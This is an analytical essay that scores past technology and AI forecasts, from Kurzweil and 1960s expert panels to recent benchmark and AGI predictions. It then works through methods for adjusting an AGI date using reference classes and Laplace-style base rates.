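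The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions as 7% accurate. He was checking the popular claim that 86% of them had come true, which comes from the same count of 127 out of 147, and he graded the Wikipedia list that one of the claim's promoters had cited.

These scores range from 7% to 94%, partly because Armstrong's volunteers and Luu graded different lists of predictions. Even Armstrong's two groups, which graded the same list on the same scale, differed by 12 percentage points. Many of the predictions are vague, and a sympathetic reader will accept a laboratory prototype as proof that a technology is "common". Near misses are also hard to score. Kurzweil predicted a tipping point for solar power around 2010, and one of his defenders objected to counting that as wrong because Spain reached it in 2012.

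How a grader divides up the text also changes the score. The book predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads will still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50%. Dividing the text can also lower the score. If three statements depend on a fourth that is false, a strict grader counts four errors where Kurzweil might count one.

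Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". When readers asked what the chance rate was, he admitted he had no decent way to establish it. A better baseline would be the score of an informed person who had marked the same 172 statements true or false in 1999. One reader remembered making such marks in the book's margins in high school, and hoped to find the copy.

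The most useful comment for judging AGI dates came from a reader who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions and was looking over those for 2019. He thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but did much better on software. Speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived, several only in the last few years before the deadline, while carbon nanotube computer chips had not. This suggests that a forecast's accuracy depends more on the technology than on the forecaster, although it is one reader's impression and not a count.

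Luu thinks Kurzweil's forecasts failed because he applies one idea, accelerating exponential growth, to every subject without learning how any of them works. For lifespans, Kurzweil rounded up the yearly gains. For computer chips, he predicted that growth would speed up, even though semiconductor engineers widely expected it to slow down and lecturers were already teaching undergraduates why. The chip example matters because Kurzweil should have been at his best in computing.

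Luu graded other people too, starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others were too vague to score. For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as accurate, a selection he admits is biased. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. Luu thought early leaders of Microsoft had an uncannily accurate picture of which technologies would matter, though they gave no clear dates. The people who did well knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes. Holden Karnofsky looked for systematic evidence on the same question for his blog Cold Takes and came to a more favourable view of futurists, which Luu disputes.

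If Luu is right, a forecaster's knowledge of machine learning should matter more than whether they belong to the transhumanist circle. But older forecasts of AI show that expertise doesn't guarantee an accurate date.

### Lists from the 1960s

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a forecasting study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. They asked panels of experts when future developments would happen, showed them a summary of the group's answers, and asked again. The median expert expected automatic translation in the early 1970s, fusion power in the mid-1980s, a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test by about 1990, and drugs that would add fifty years to human life around 2050.

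Good machine translation arrived more than forty years late, and fusion power stations still don't exist. AI systems only began to approach the IQ forecast in the 2020s, after more than twice the wait the experts expected. These experts were mainstream scientists and engineers writing before the transhumanist movement existed, but they made the kind of error that sceptics now attribute to transhumanism. They also expected AI to arrive about sixty years before a treatment for ageing, and so far that order looks right.

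The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a longer list in *The Year 2000* (1967), with a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a ridiculous one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

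Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computing or communications: cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The fourth concerned uses for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concerned human hibernation, and the other two concerned digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. This fits the idea that computing forecasts do better than biological ones, but these eight are a small sample from the extremes of a hundred forecasts. The computing forecasts were also easier. No human had ever hibernated, whereas "pervasive business use of computers" was an extension of what companies were already doing in 1967.

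Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a better chance than that. If they gave all hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was

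0.45 × 0.10² + 0.55 × 0.90² = 0.45,

compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

### The AI forecasts that were too slow

In most of the errors so far, the technology arrived later than predicted. Recent AI forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, which is a delay ratio of between 1 and 3.

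Todd's best example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he joined a panel of forecasters and predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The actual top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
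|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

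The third row measures tasks by how long they take a person. Todd had predicted six hours for this measure, and in October his prediction looked on track.

The largest error concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The wait was less than two years instead of the expected thirty or so, a delay ratio of about 0.06. For the 1995 nanotechnology panel, the ratio is at least 1.9 and still rising.

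Todd did little better. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. He had assumed a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated AI progress. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he often picked a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes roughly as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for a long time and then become high within a year or two. A group of forecasters made a similar mistake in August 2021, when they expected AI to score 12.7% on a set of school competition problems by the following summer, but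 it scored 50.3%.

Some forecasters did get the benchmarks right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people to a survey that the AI Digest, a project with a monthly newsletter, ran around the start of 2025. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and most expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were:

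| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

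While the survey was under way, OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench Verified score to 71.7%, so some respondents had a better starting point than the table suggests. Respondents came within a percentage point on FrontierMath, but overestimated SWE-Bench Verified and underestimated Cybench. These AI enthusiasts were therefore more accurate than the more cautious forecasters Todd describes, at least over one year.

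Even the survey's respondents predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated figure for OpenAI. The more aggressive respondents tripled that figure, but tripling a better starting figure of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public worry about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

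### The AI dates that were too early

Forecasts of when human-level AI itself would arrive have a very different record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online collection, includes six well-known forecasts by founders of the field and other prominent scientists. Only the chess forecast has a final delay ratio.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date | Horizon (years) | Delay ratio in 2026 |
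|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 10 | 3.9 (happened in 1997) |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1985 | 20 | At least 3.1 |
| Good, 1965 | "Ultraintelligent" machine | 2000 | 35 | At least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Problem of AI "substantially solved" | 1997 | 30 | At least 2.0 |
| Minsky, 1970 | Machine with average human intelligence | 1978 | 8 | At least 7.0 |
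| Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | 2010 | 22 | At least 1.7 |

A collection of incorrect predictions can't provide a failure rate, and it is debatable whether some of these events have happened. Someone who thinks that a 2026 chatbot has the general intelligence of an average person would say that Minsky's machine has arrived, about half a century late. But the table rules out one defence of AGI dates, that only nanotechnologists and longevity enthusiasts were badly wrong. Four of these six forecasts have ratios above the assembler panel's minimum of 1.9, and the other two have ratios of 1.7.

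More recent predictions have mostly failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. The one success was AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton thought hospitals could stop training radiologists because AI would replace them by 2021. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

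The site counts four of five predictions as failures, while Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The site scores whether the event happened by the date, so a forecast that comes true eight months late is a miss, while Todd measures how late it was. The site also picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Of the four misses, only Musk's is about general intelligence.

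*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming vastly superhuman around the end of 2027. John Clark (2026) wrote in *Human extinction outlook*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, that by April 2026 the group had moved the date to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because progress had been slower than they expected.

Yet Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The original date was about 32 months away, so at that pace the wait would be

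32 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 36 months, or 32 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 46 months,

which gives a date between spring 2028 and early 2029. On revenue the scenario was too cautious. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. The late-2027 date was also the authors' single most likely outcome, and their even-odds dates were later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median for AGI of around 2031.

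### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who described Maes's talk, is one of the few sceptics to put his own dates on record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050, and promised to score them every year. In each one he predicts that something will happen "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050. He marks a prediction green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

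After the first year, Brooks (2019) had five predictions in green and none in red or blue. Most of his predictions were "no earlier than" predictions, which have the opposite bias to an enthusiast's dates. Before 2030, a prediction that something will happen *by* the end of that year can come true but can't fail, while a prediction that it will happen *no earlier than* 2030 can fail but can't come true. If progress stops altogether, every "by" prediction will fail and every "no earlier than" prediction will succeed.

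One of Brooks's predictions has probably failed already. He expected that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks's rules exclude cars that a human operates remotely, so he could object that Waymo's staff sometimes help the cars from a distance, but the staff give advice and the car does the driving. His forecast for chatbots was more accurate. He expected the first laboratory demonstration of a chatbot that could follow a long context without falling into obvious patterns to come in 2023 at the earliest, with products in 2025, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

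His predictions closest to AGI are still open. He expects no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or to understand its own existence as a six-year-old does before 2050. Both predictions are about robots, so even a very capable chatbot wouldn't refute them.

### Why benchmark forecasts don't settle AGI dates

Enthusiasts can cite benchmark and revenue forecasts that were too low, and sceptics can cite AGI dates that were too early. Both are right because these are different kinds of forecast. A benchmark forecast can extend the recent trend in a defined score by a year or two. AGI has no agreed score, so a forecaster who wants to extend a trend must first decide which one leads to AGI.

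The AI Digest survey allows a direct check on whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting AGI. It asked respondents when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", or machines that outdo human workers at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So the year's benchmark results gave no reason to prefer one group's AGI dates to the other's.

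People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. His disagreement with Lifland is largely about how much a high benchmark score proves. Benchmark tasks tend to give quick feedback and involve one thing at a time. A real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many people working in parallel, and it's often unclear for months whether an idea was any good.

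Forecasts of AI's effects give some support to Erdil's side. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The revenue figures are evidence for the other side, since customers usually don't pay $100 billion a year for products that aren't useful. But a company can earn a great deal from tools that help people with their work long before any machine can do all of it.

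The mathematics results are harder for sceptics to dismiss because the survey question about open problems concerned original research, not a benchmark with known answers. Many people would have listed original research among the last things AI would learn, and the median expert was wrong by 28 years. This is good evidence that AI researchers can badly overestimate how long AI will take to learn a difficult intellectual skill, but weaker evidence about jobs that involve manual work, customers or slow experiments, where a computer can't check the answer.

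### Current AGI dates

Company leaders give the earliest dates, usually for milestones short of replacing every worker. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AGI, which he defines as having all human cognitive abilities, was five to ten years away.

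In late 2025, the combined user forecast for the main AGI question on the website Metaculus was the early 2030s. The question defines AGI unusually concretely, as a single system that can pass a long conversation test against expert judges, do very well on exams and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car from its parts. A system that could automate most office work would therefore not qualify if it failed to assemble the car.

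Surveys of experts give the latest dates, though the young professionals in the AI Digest survey were closer to the companies.

| Who, and when they answered | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, by April 2026 | Vastly superhuman AI | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
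| Kurzweil | AGI | 2029 |
| AI Digest survey respondents, about the start of 2025 | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | Half said by 2030, 90% by 2040 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 |
| Metaculus users, late 2025 | Conversation, exams, programming and a model car | Early 2030s |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beats a top professional at most non-physical tasks | 2047 |
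| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap of more than twenty years between the top and bottom of the table. The 2023 researchers and the AI Digest's respondents dated the same event, yet their middle answers were 17 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the panel of experts and superforecasters from spring 2026, and it also runs the panel on which Todd's 32% for FrontierMath was among the more optimistic forecasts. The spring 2026 panel's AGI dates may be too late for the same reasons that the FrontierMath forecasts were too low, or the institute's forecasters may have been wrong about mathematics but right about most other work.

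Anthropic's forecast has the earliest date. Its terms "most disciplines" and "Nobel Prize winners" are open to dispute, especially since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI has made its most striking discoveries. Anyone who plans to score the forecast should write down the criteria before the window closes in early 2027.

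## Turning the record into an adjustment of an AGI date

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, a median wait of five years. A reader who knows how the assembler and the early AI forecasts turned out could ignore this date or move it later, but it would be a mistake to conclude that AGI must be a long way off.

### Ignoring a forecast and reversing it

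If enthusiasts would say "20 years" whether or not AGI was 20 years away, their statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A listener who gave AGI by 2046 a 40% chance before hearing them started with odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1 doesn't change them, so the listener should still say 40%.

The enthusiasts' prediction of "20 years" would lower the estimate only if they were more likely to make it when it is false. Suppose they make it 60% of the time if AGI is coming by 2046 and 90% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is then 0.67, and the estimate falls to 31%. But someone who argues this way needs to explain why enthusiasts would be less likely to predict AGI within 20 years when it is that close.

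Yudkowsky made the general point in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), arguing that negating a badly reasoned conclusion doesn't reliably produce a true one. In a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes, he says that the existence of embarrassing believers in flying saucers can't be evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults.

*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts this but points out that learning about a bias can still lower an estimate. Suppose a Mormon archaeologist announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and a reader raises their estimate that this is true. If the reader then learns that Mormons already believe it, they will give the announcement less weight, and their estimate will fall back to where it was before.

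The same can happen with AGI. If the listener had first trusted the enthusiasts and given their statement a likelihood ratio of 3, the estimate would have risen from 40% to 67%. On learning that the enthusiasts always say "20 years", the listener should return to 40%. This drop only corrects the earlier mistake, though the listener may take it as evidence that AGI is late.

One commenter on the reply described a case where the estimate should fall further. If many people badly want evidence for a claim and find very little after years of searching, the evidence probably isn't there. This counts somewhat against the assembler, but it is hard to use against AI because people looking for evidence there have found a great deal.

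A listener who ignores someone's AGI date can still treat a test result that person reports as evidence, if anyone can check it. The listener may have to ignore some of the person's arguments, though. The Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* explains that if false arguments sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then an argument's convincingness is no evidence that it is true.

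Lengthening a forecast, or combining it with the record of past predictions, is worthwhile only if the forecaster would have given a different date on different evidence. If someone always says "20 years", doubling the wait gives "40 years" every time, which is no more informative.

### Stretching the date

The simplest adjustment multiplies the forecaster's wait by the delay in past cases. The 1995 *Wired* panel expected to wait 16 years on average for an assembler, and 31 years have passed:

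5 × 31 ÷ 16 ≈ 9.7 years

This moves the AGI date from the end of 2031 to the autumn of 2036. The later date is a minimum, because there is still no assembler. If the first one appears in 2060, the factor will be 65 ÷ 16 ≈ 4.1 and the AGI date will be early 2047. If none ever appears, the factor has no upper limit and the method gives no date.

Other calculations are just as easy to defend. Averaging the panellists' individual ratios gives 2.8 instead of 1.9, and a wait of 14 years. Smalley, the only panellist with a five-year horizon, has a ratio of at least 6.2, which would turn five years into at least 31. Adding the panel's average lateness of 15 years, instead of multiplying, gives a wait of 20 years. Multiplying assumes that lateness grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, and five forecasts about one machine can't show whether it does.

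The panel's errors are also correlated, because all five researchers were waiting for the same invention. If *n* forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and fifty carry only as much as 1.24. The formula also applies to current AGI forecasters, who read one another's work and watch the same models.

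### Mixing the forecast with the record

A mixture keeps the forecast and the reference class, and gives each a weight. Suppose the inside view gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, the class gives 10%, and the class gets a weight of 20%:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A weight of 50% on the class would give 30%, and a weight of 80% would give 18%. The record doesn't show which weight to use. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example could estimate a weight from how well past guesses had ranked manuscripts, but there are no past AGI forecasts that came true at different times.

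The mixture affects late dates much more than the median. If each view gives AGI the same chance every year until it arrives, about 13% on the inside view and 2.1% in the class, then putting 20% weight on the class moves the median from 5 years to 6.5. But the date by which AGI is 90% likely moves from 2043 to 2062, because a fifth of the forecast now comes from a view in which AGI usually takes decades.

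Armstrong and Sotala recommended something close to this after studying their database of AI predictions. They saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI date, but did not say that dates should move later. Mixing in a slower class does widen the range, though mostly on the late side.

The weight has to change as time passes. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, shows this with the example of a red button. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under another it has no chance. Someone who always gives the two theories equal weight should think there is at least a 50% chance that the button will stay silent however often it is pressed. But equal weights also imply a 25% chance of a sound on each press, so the chance of silence after three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. The contradiction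 disappears if each silent press increases the weight on the second theory.

For AGI, suppose 2031 ends without it. The class gave that outcome a 90% chance and the inside view gave it 50%, so the weight on the class should rise from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 31%.

### Starting from a base rate

The third method does without the forecast. It starts from how long people have tried to build AGI without success, and the usual tool is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in N years of trying, the rule gives it this chance of happening in the next year:

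1 ÷ (N + 2)

The rule assumes that the yearly chance is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so N is 70 at the end of 2026 and the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72. For the next five years, multiply the chances of failure:

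71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 = 71/76 ≈ 93.4%

That leaves a 6.6% chance by the end of 2031. The median date is 2097, another 71 years away.

One flaw in the rule is that the answer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in a decade. The first treats the decade as one trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The second treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's version avoids this. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is

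1 ÷ (1 + t/T).

This gives a 6.7% chance of AGI by 2031, almost the same as before, because the seventy-year record is much longer than either the time unit or the forecast period.

A worse flaw is that the initial probabilities from Laplace's rule are far too high. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that it would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

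Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, which he estimates from several reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests for AGI |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
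| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most informative and mathematics the least, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. His central figure is 1/300, which is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century of starting, and his preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the idea of a "first trial" useless because AI research has no clear-cut first attempt, but the 25% version of the figure doesn't use that idea.

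If the first-year chance is 1/G, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(G + n). The table applies this formula to AGI by the end of 2031. Davidson suggests 2000 as an alternative start because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then. The last column starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | From 2000 | From 2012 |
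|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 6.6% | 15.6% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, choosing 2012 instead of 1956 as the start date nearly quadruples the resulting probability. Under Davidson's lower figures, the start date hardly matters, because someone who always expected a long wait learns little from a few more failures. The result depends instead on the probability assigned to the first year, which is also a judgment. Seventy years of failed attempts are therefore a weak argument for a very low probability. Anyone who ends up near 0.5% must have believed, before the research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

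Years are also a crude measure of effort. *Futurism's Track Record* advises forecasters to follow many inputs to innovation, and Davidson repeats his calculation with trials based on the number of researchers and on computing power. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts research effort and 15% when he counts computing. His combined estimate, which allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that the combined estimate would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, which it did.

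None of these figures is based on the transhumanist record, but the record can help test them. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested that the same prior should work for longevity escape velocity. Suppose that serious work on escape velocity, the assembler, cryonics revival and uploading all began in 1995. If each had a first-year chance of 1/300, there is a 67% chance that none would have arrived after 31 years. At 1/100, that chance is 34%. The absence of all four therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one, and by less if one missing technology delayed the others.

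### Adding what AI can already do

Davidson describes his prior as what a person should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing only about the yearly inputs to AI research and that AGI had not yet been built. The prior deliberately leaves out all evidence of what AI can do, so a forecaster must add that evidence afterwards.

Davidson's starting probability of 1.3% for AGI by 2031 is equivalent to odds of 5 to 369. To raise it to 50%, the evidence from AI's progress must be 74 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2031 as it is if AGI isn't. Starting from Laplace's 6.6%, the evidence must be 14 times as probable. Evidence that is 10 times as probable would raise Davidson's figure to 12% and Laplace's to 41%.

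If AGI is less than five years away, systems as good as those of 2026 were almost certain to exist by now. The ratio therefore depends on how likely such systems would be if AGI were further off. Someone who puts that chance at one in 74 can start from Davidson's prior and agree with the five-year forecast. Someone who thinks AI could easily become this good at mathematics and programming while still lacking much of what a job requires might put it at one in five, and from the same prior would get a probability of only 6%.

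### Arguments for giving the record little weight

The best reason to give the assembler and related technologies little weight is that people can measure AI's progress. In August, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten mathematical problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried at that price without success.

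That omission matters less than it seems. At Davidson's rate of one conjecture in 170 solved each year, researchers would need about 1,700 open problems to expect ten solutions in a year. The old rate therefore no longer applies unless OpenAI tried about that many.

A steady rate may never have been a good guide to progress in mathematics. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They thought people predicted grind fairly well and insight badly. Their examples of insight included famous mathematical conjectures, and they thought any date for solving one needed a much wider margin of error.

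Testing whether a fixed rate holds takes time and careful counting. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) listed 206 conjectures so that the rule's predictions could later be compared with what happened. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But some had been solved years earlier, and the site's users had only rediscovered or checked the solutions.

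The reply to the argument from measured progress is that most work, unlike a proof, can't be checked. Experts forecast best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, according to the research that Armstrong and Sotala review. Benchmark forecasters get that feedback every year, but AGI forecasters have never had any. Measured progress is therefore a strong reason to give the assembler less weight when forecasting mathematics, but a weaker reason to do so when forecasting AGI.

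AGI also differs from the assembler in investment, since the assembler never had a serious budget. Counting researchers or computing power instead of years raises Davidson's estimate by a factor of two to four. But more spending also means more failed trials, so if ten times as much computing has not produced AGI, that is stronger evidence of difficulty than a decade of little investment would be. The effect of investment will also fade if budgets stop growing, because each new trial in his model requires a 1% increase in the total effort so far.

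A lack of income from working products probably helped delay the assembler. AI companies have such income, but that doesn't show that the remaining steps to AGI are short, because customers may be content with tools that never become AGI.

Finally, many people who expect AGI soon have no connection with transhumanism, so the transhumanists' record is weak evidence about them. A reference class defined by the technology still applies, since mainstream experts in the 1960s were badly wrong too. The less committed forecasters don't support the five-year date either. Broad surveys of AI researchers, which include many people with no interest in living forever, give medians near 2050.

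### Arguments for giving it more

Vague definitions make AGI forecasts resemble some of the worst predictions about nanotechnology. A forecaster who never says what would count as AGI can claim success early or postpone failure indefinitely. But vagueness is no reason to add years to a forecast, because a loose definition is met sooner. It is better to settle on a definition first and then adjust the date for that event. Base rates give little help in choosing dates for similar definitions. Davidson concedes that his judgments might not change if the definition of AGI were slightly harder or easier to meet.

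Commercial motives are a better reason for doubt. A company that needs investors may announce an early AGI date whatever the evidence, which brings the likelihood ratio of its announcement close to 1. The right response is then to ignore the company's date, because moving it later would keep an uninformative number in the calculation, and to look for forecasts from people with no commercial interest in the date.

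The most serious argument for a large weight is that AGI may require steps that benchmarks miss, such as learning from months of experience on a job. Using Laplace's rule, Davidson calculates a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if it requires one thing that nobody had achieved between 1956 and 2020. The chance falls to 4% if it requires two such things that are independent, and to 0.8% if it requires three.

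These figures depend on the missing steps being unrelated, which Davidson calls an aggressive assumption. One advance in learning might supply several abilities at once, just as larger language models improved at translation, programming and mathematics together. The argument also requires sceptics to name the missing abilities and a test for each, so that other people can check their reason for a later date. If they say only that something must be missing, they are counting the reference class twice.

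### A checklist and a table

These steps apply to any AGI date:

1. Write down what would count as AGI, and turn the forecast into a probability by a particular year.
2. Ask what evidence would have led the forecaster to give another date. If there is none, drop the date and start from a base rate.
3. Choose the reference class before calculating what it does to the date, and include technologies that arrived.
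4. Count forecasts that failed because of the same missing technology as one failure.
5. Call a stretched date a minimum if anything in the class is still missing.
6. State the weight on the class, and say what evidence would change it.
7. Correct for each bias once. If the class already reflects wishful thinking or salesmanship, don't add more years for it.
8. Give the date by which AGI is 90% likely as well as the median.
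9. Update the weight whenever a forecast date passes.

The table below applies different classes and weights to the five-year forecast. It assumes a constant yearly chance for the forecast and for every class except the two base rates in the last rows, which have their own formulas. The delay ratios come from the forecasts discussed earlier.

| Class | Median from the class alone | Median with 20% weight on it | Median with 50% weight | 90% date with 20% weight |
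|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the forecast itself) | – | 2031 | 2031 | 2043 |
| AI researchers on a major open problem in mathematics (ratio 0.06) | 2027 | 2030 | 2027 | 2041 |
| 1995 assembler panel (ratio at least 1.9) | 2036 or later | 2032 or later | 2033 or later | 2046 or later |
| Computer chess champion (ratio 3.9) | 2046 | 2033 | 2036 | 2053 |
| The class used above, with a 10% chance by 2031 | 2059 | 2033 | 2038 | 2062 |
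| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 2097 | 2033 | 2040 | 2098 |
| Davidson's 1/300 from 1956 | 2395 | 2033 | 2048 | 2395 |

The base rates in the last two rows don't account for what AI can already do, so on their own they give dates that are far too late. But at a weight of 20% they move the median by only about two years, so someone planning for the median can spend less time choosing a class. The choice matters a great deal to anyone planning for a late arrival, because the 90% date ranges from 2041 to 2395 depending on the class.
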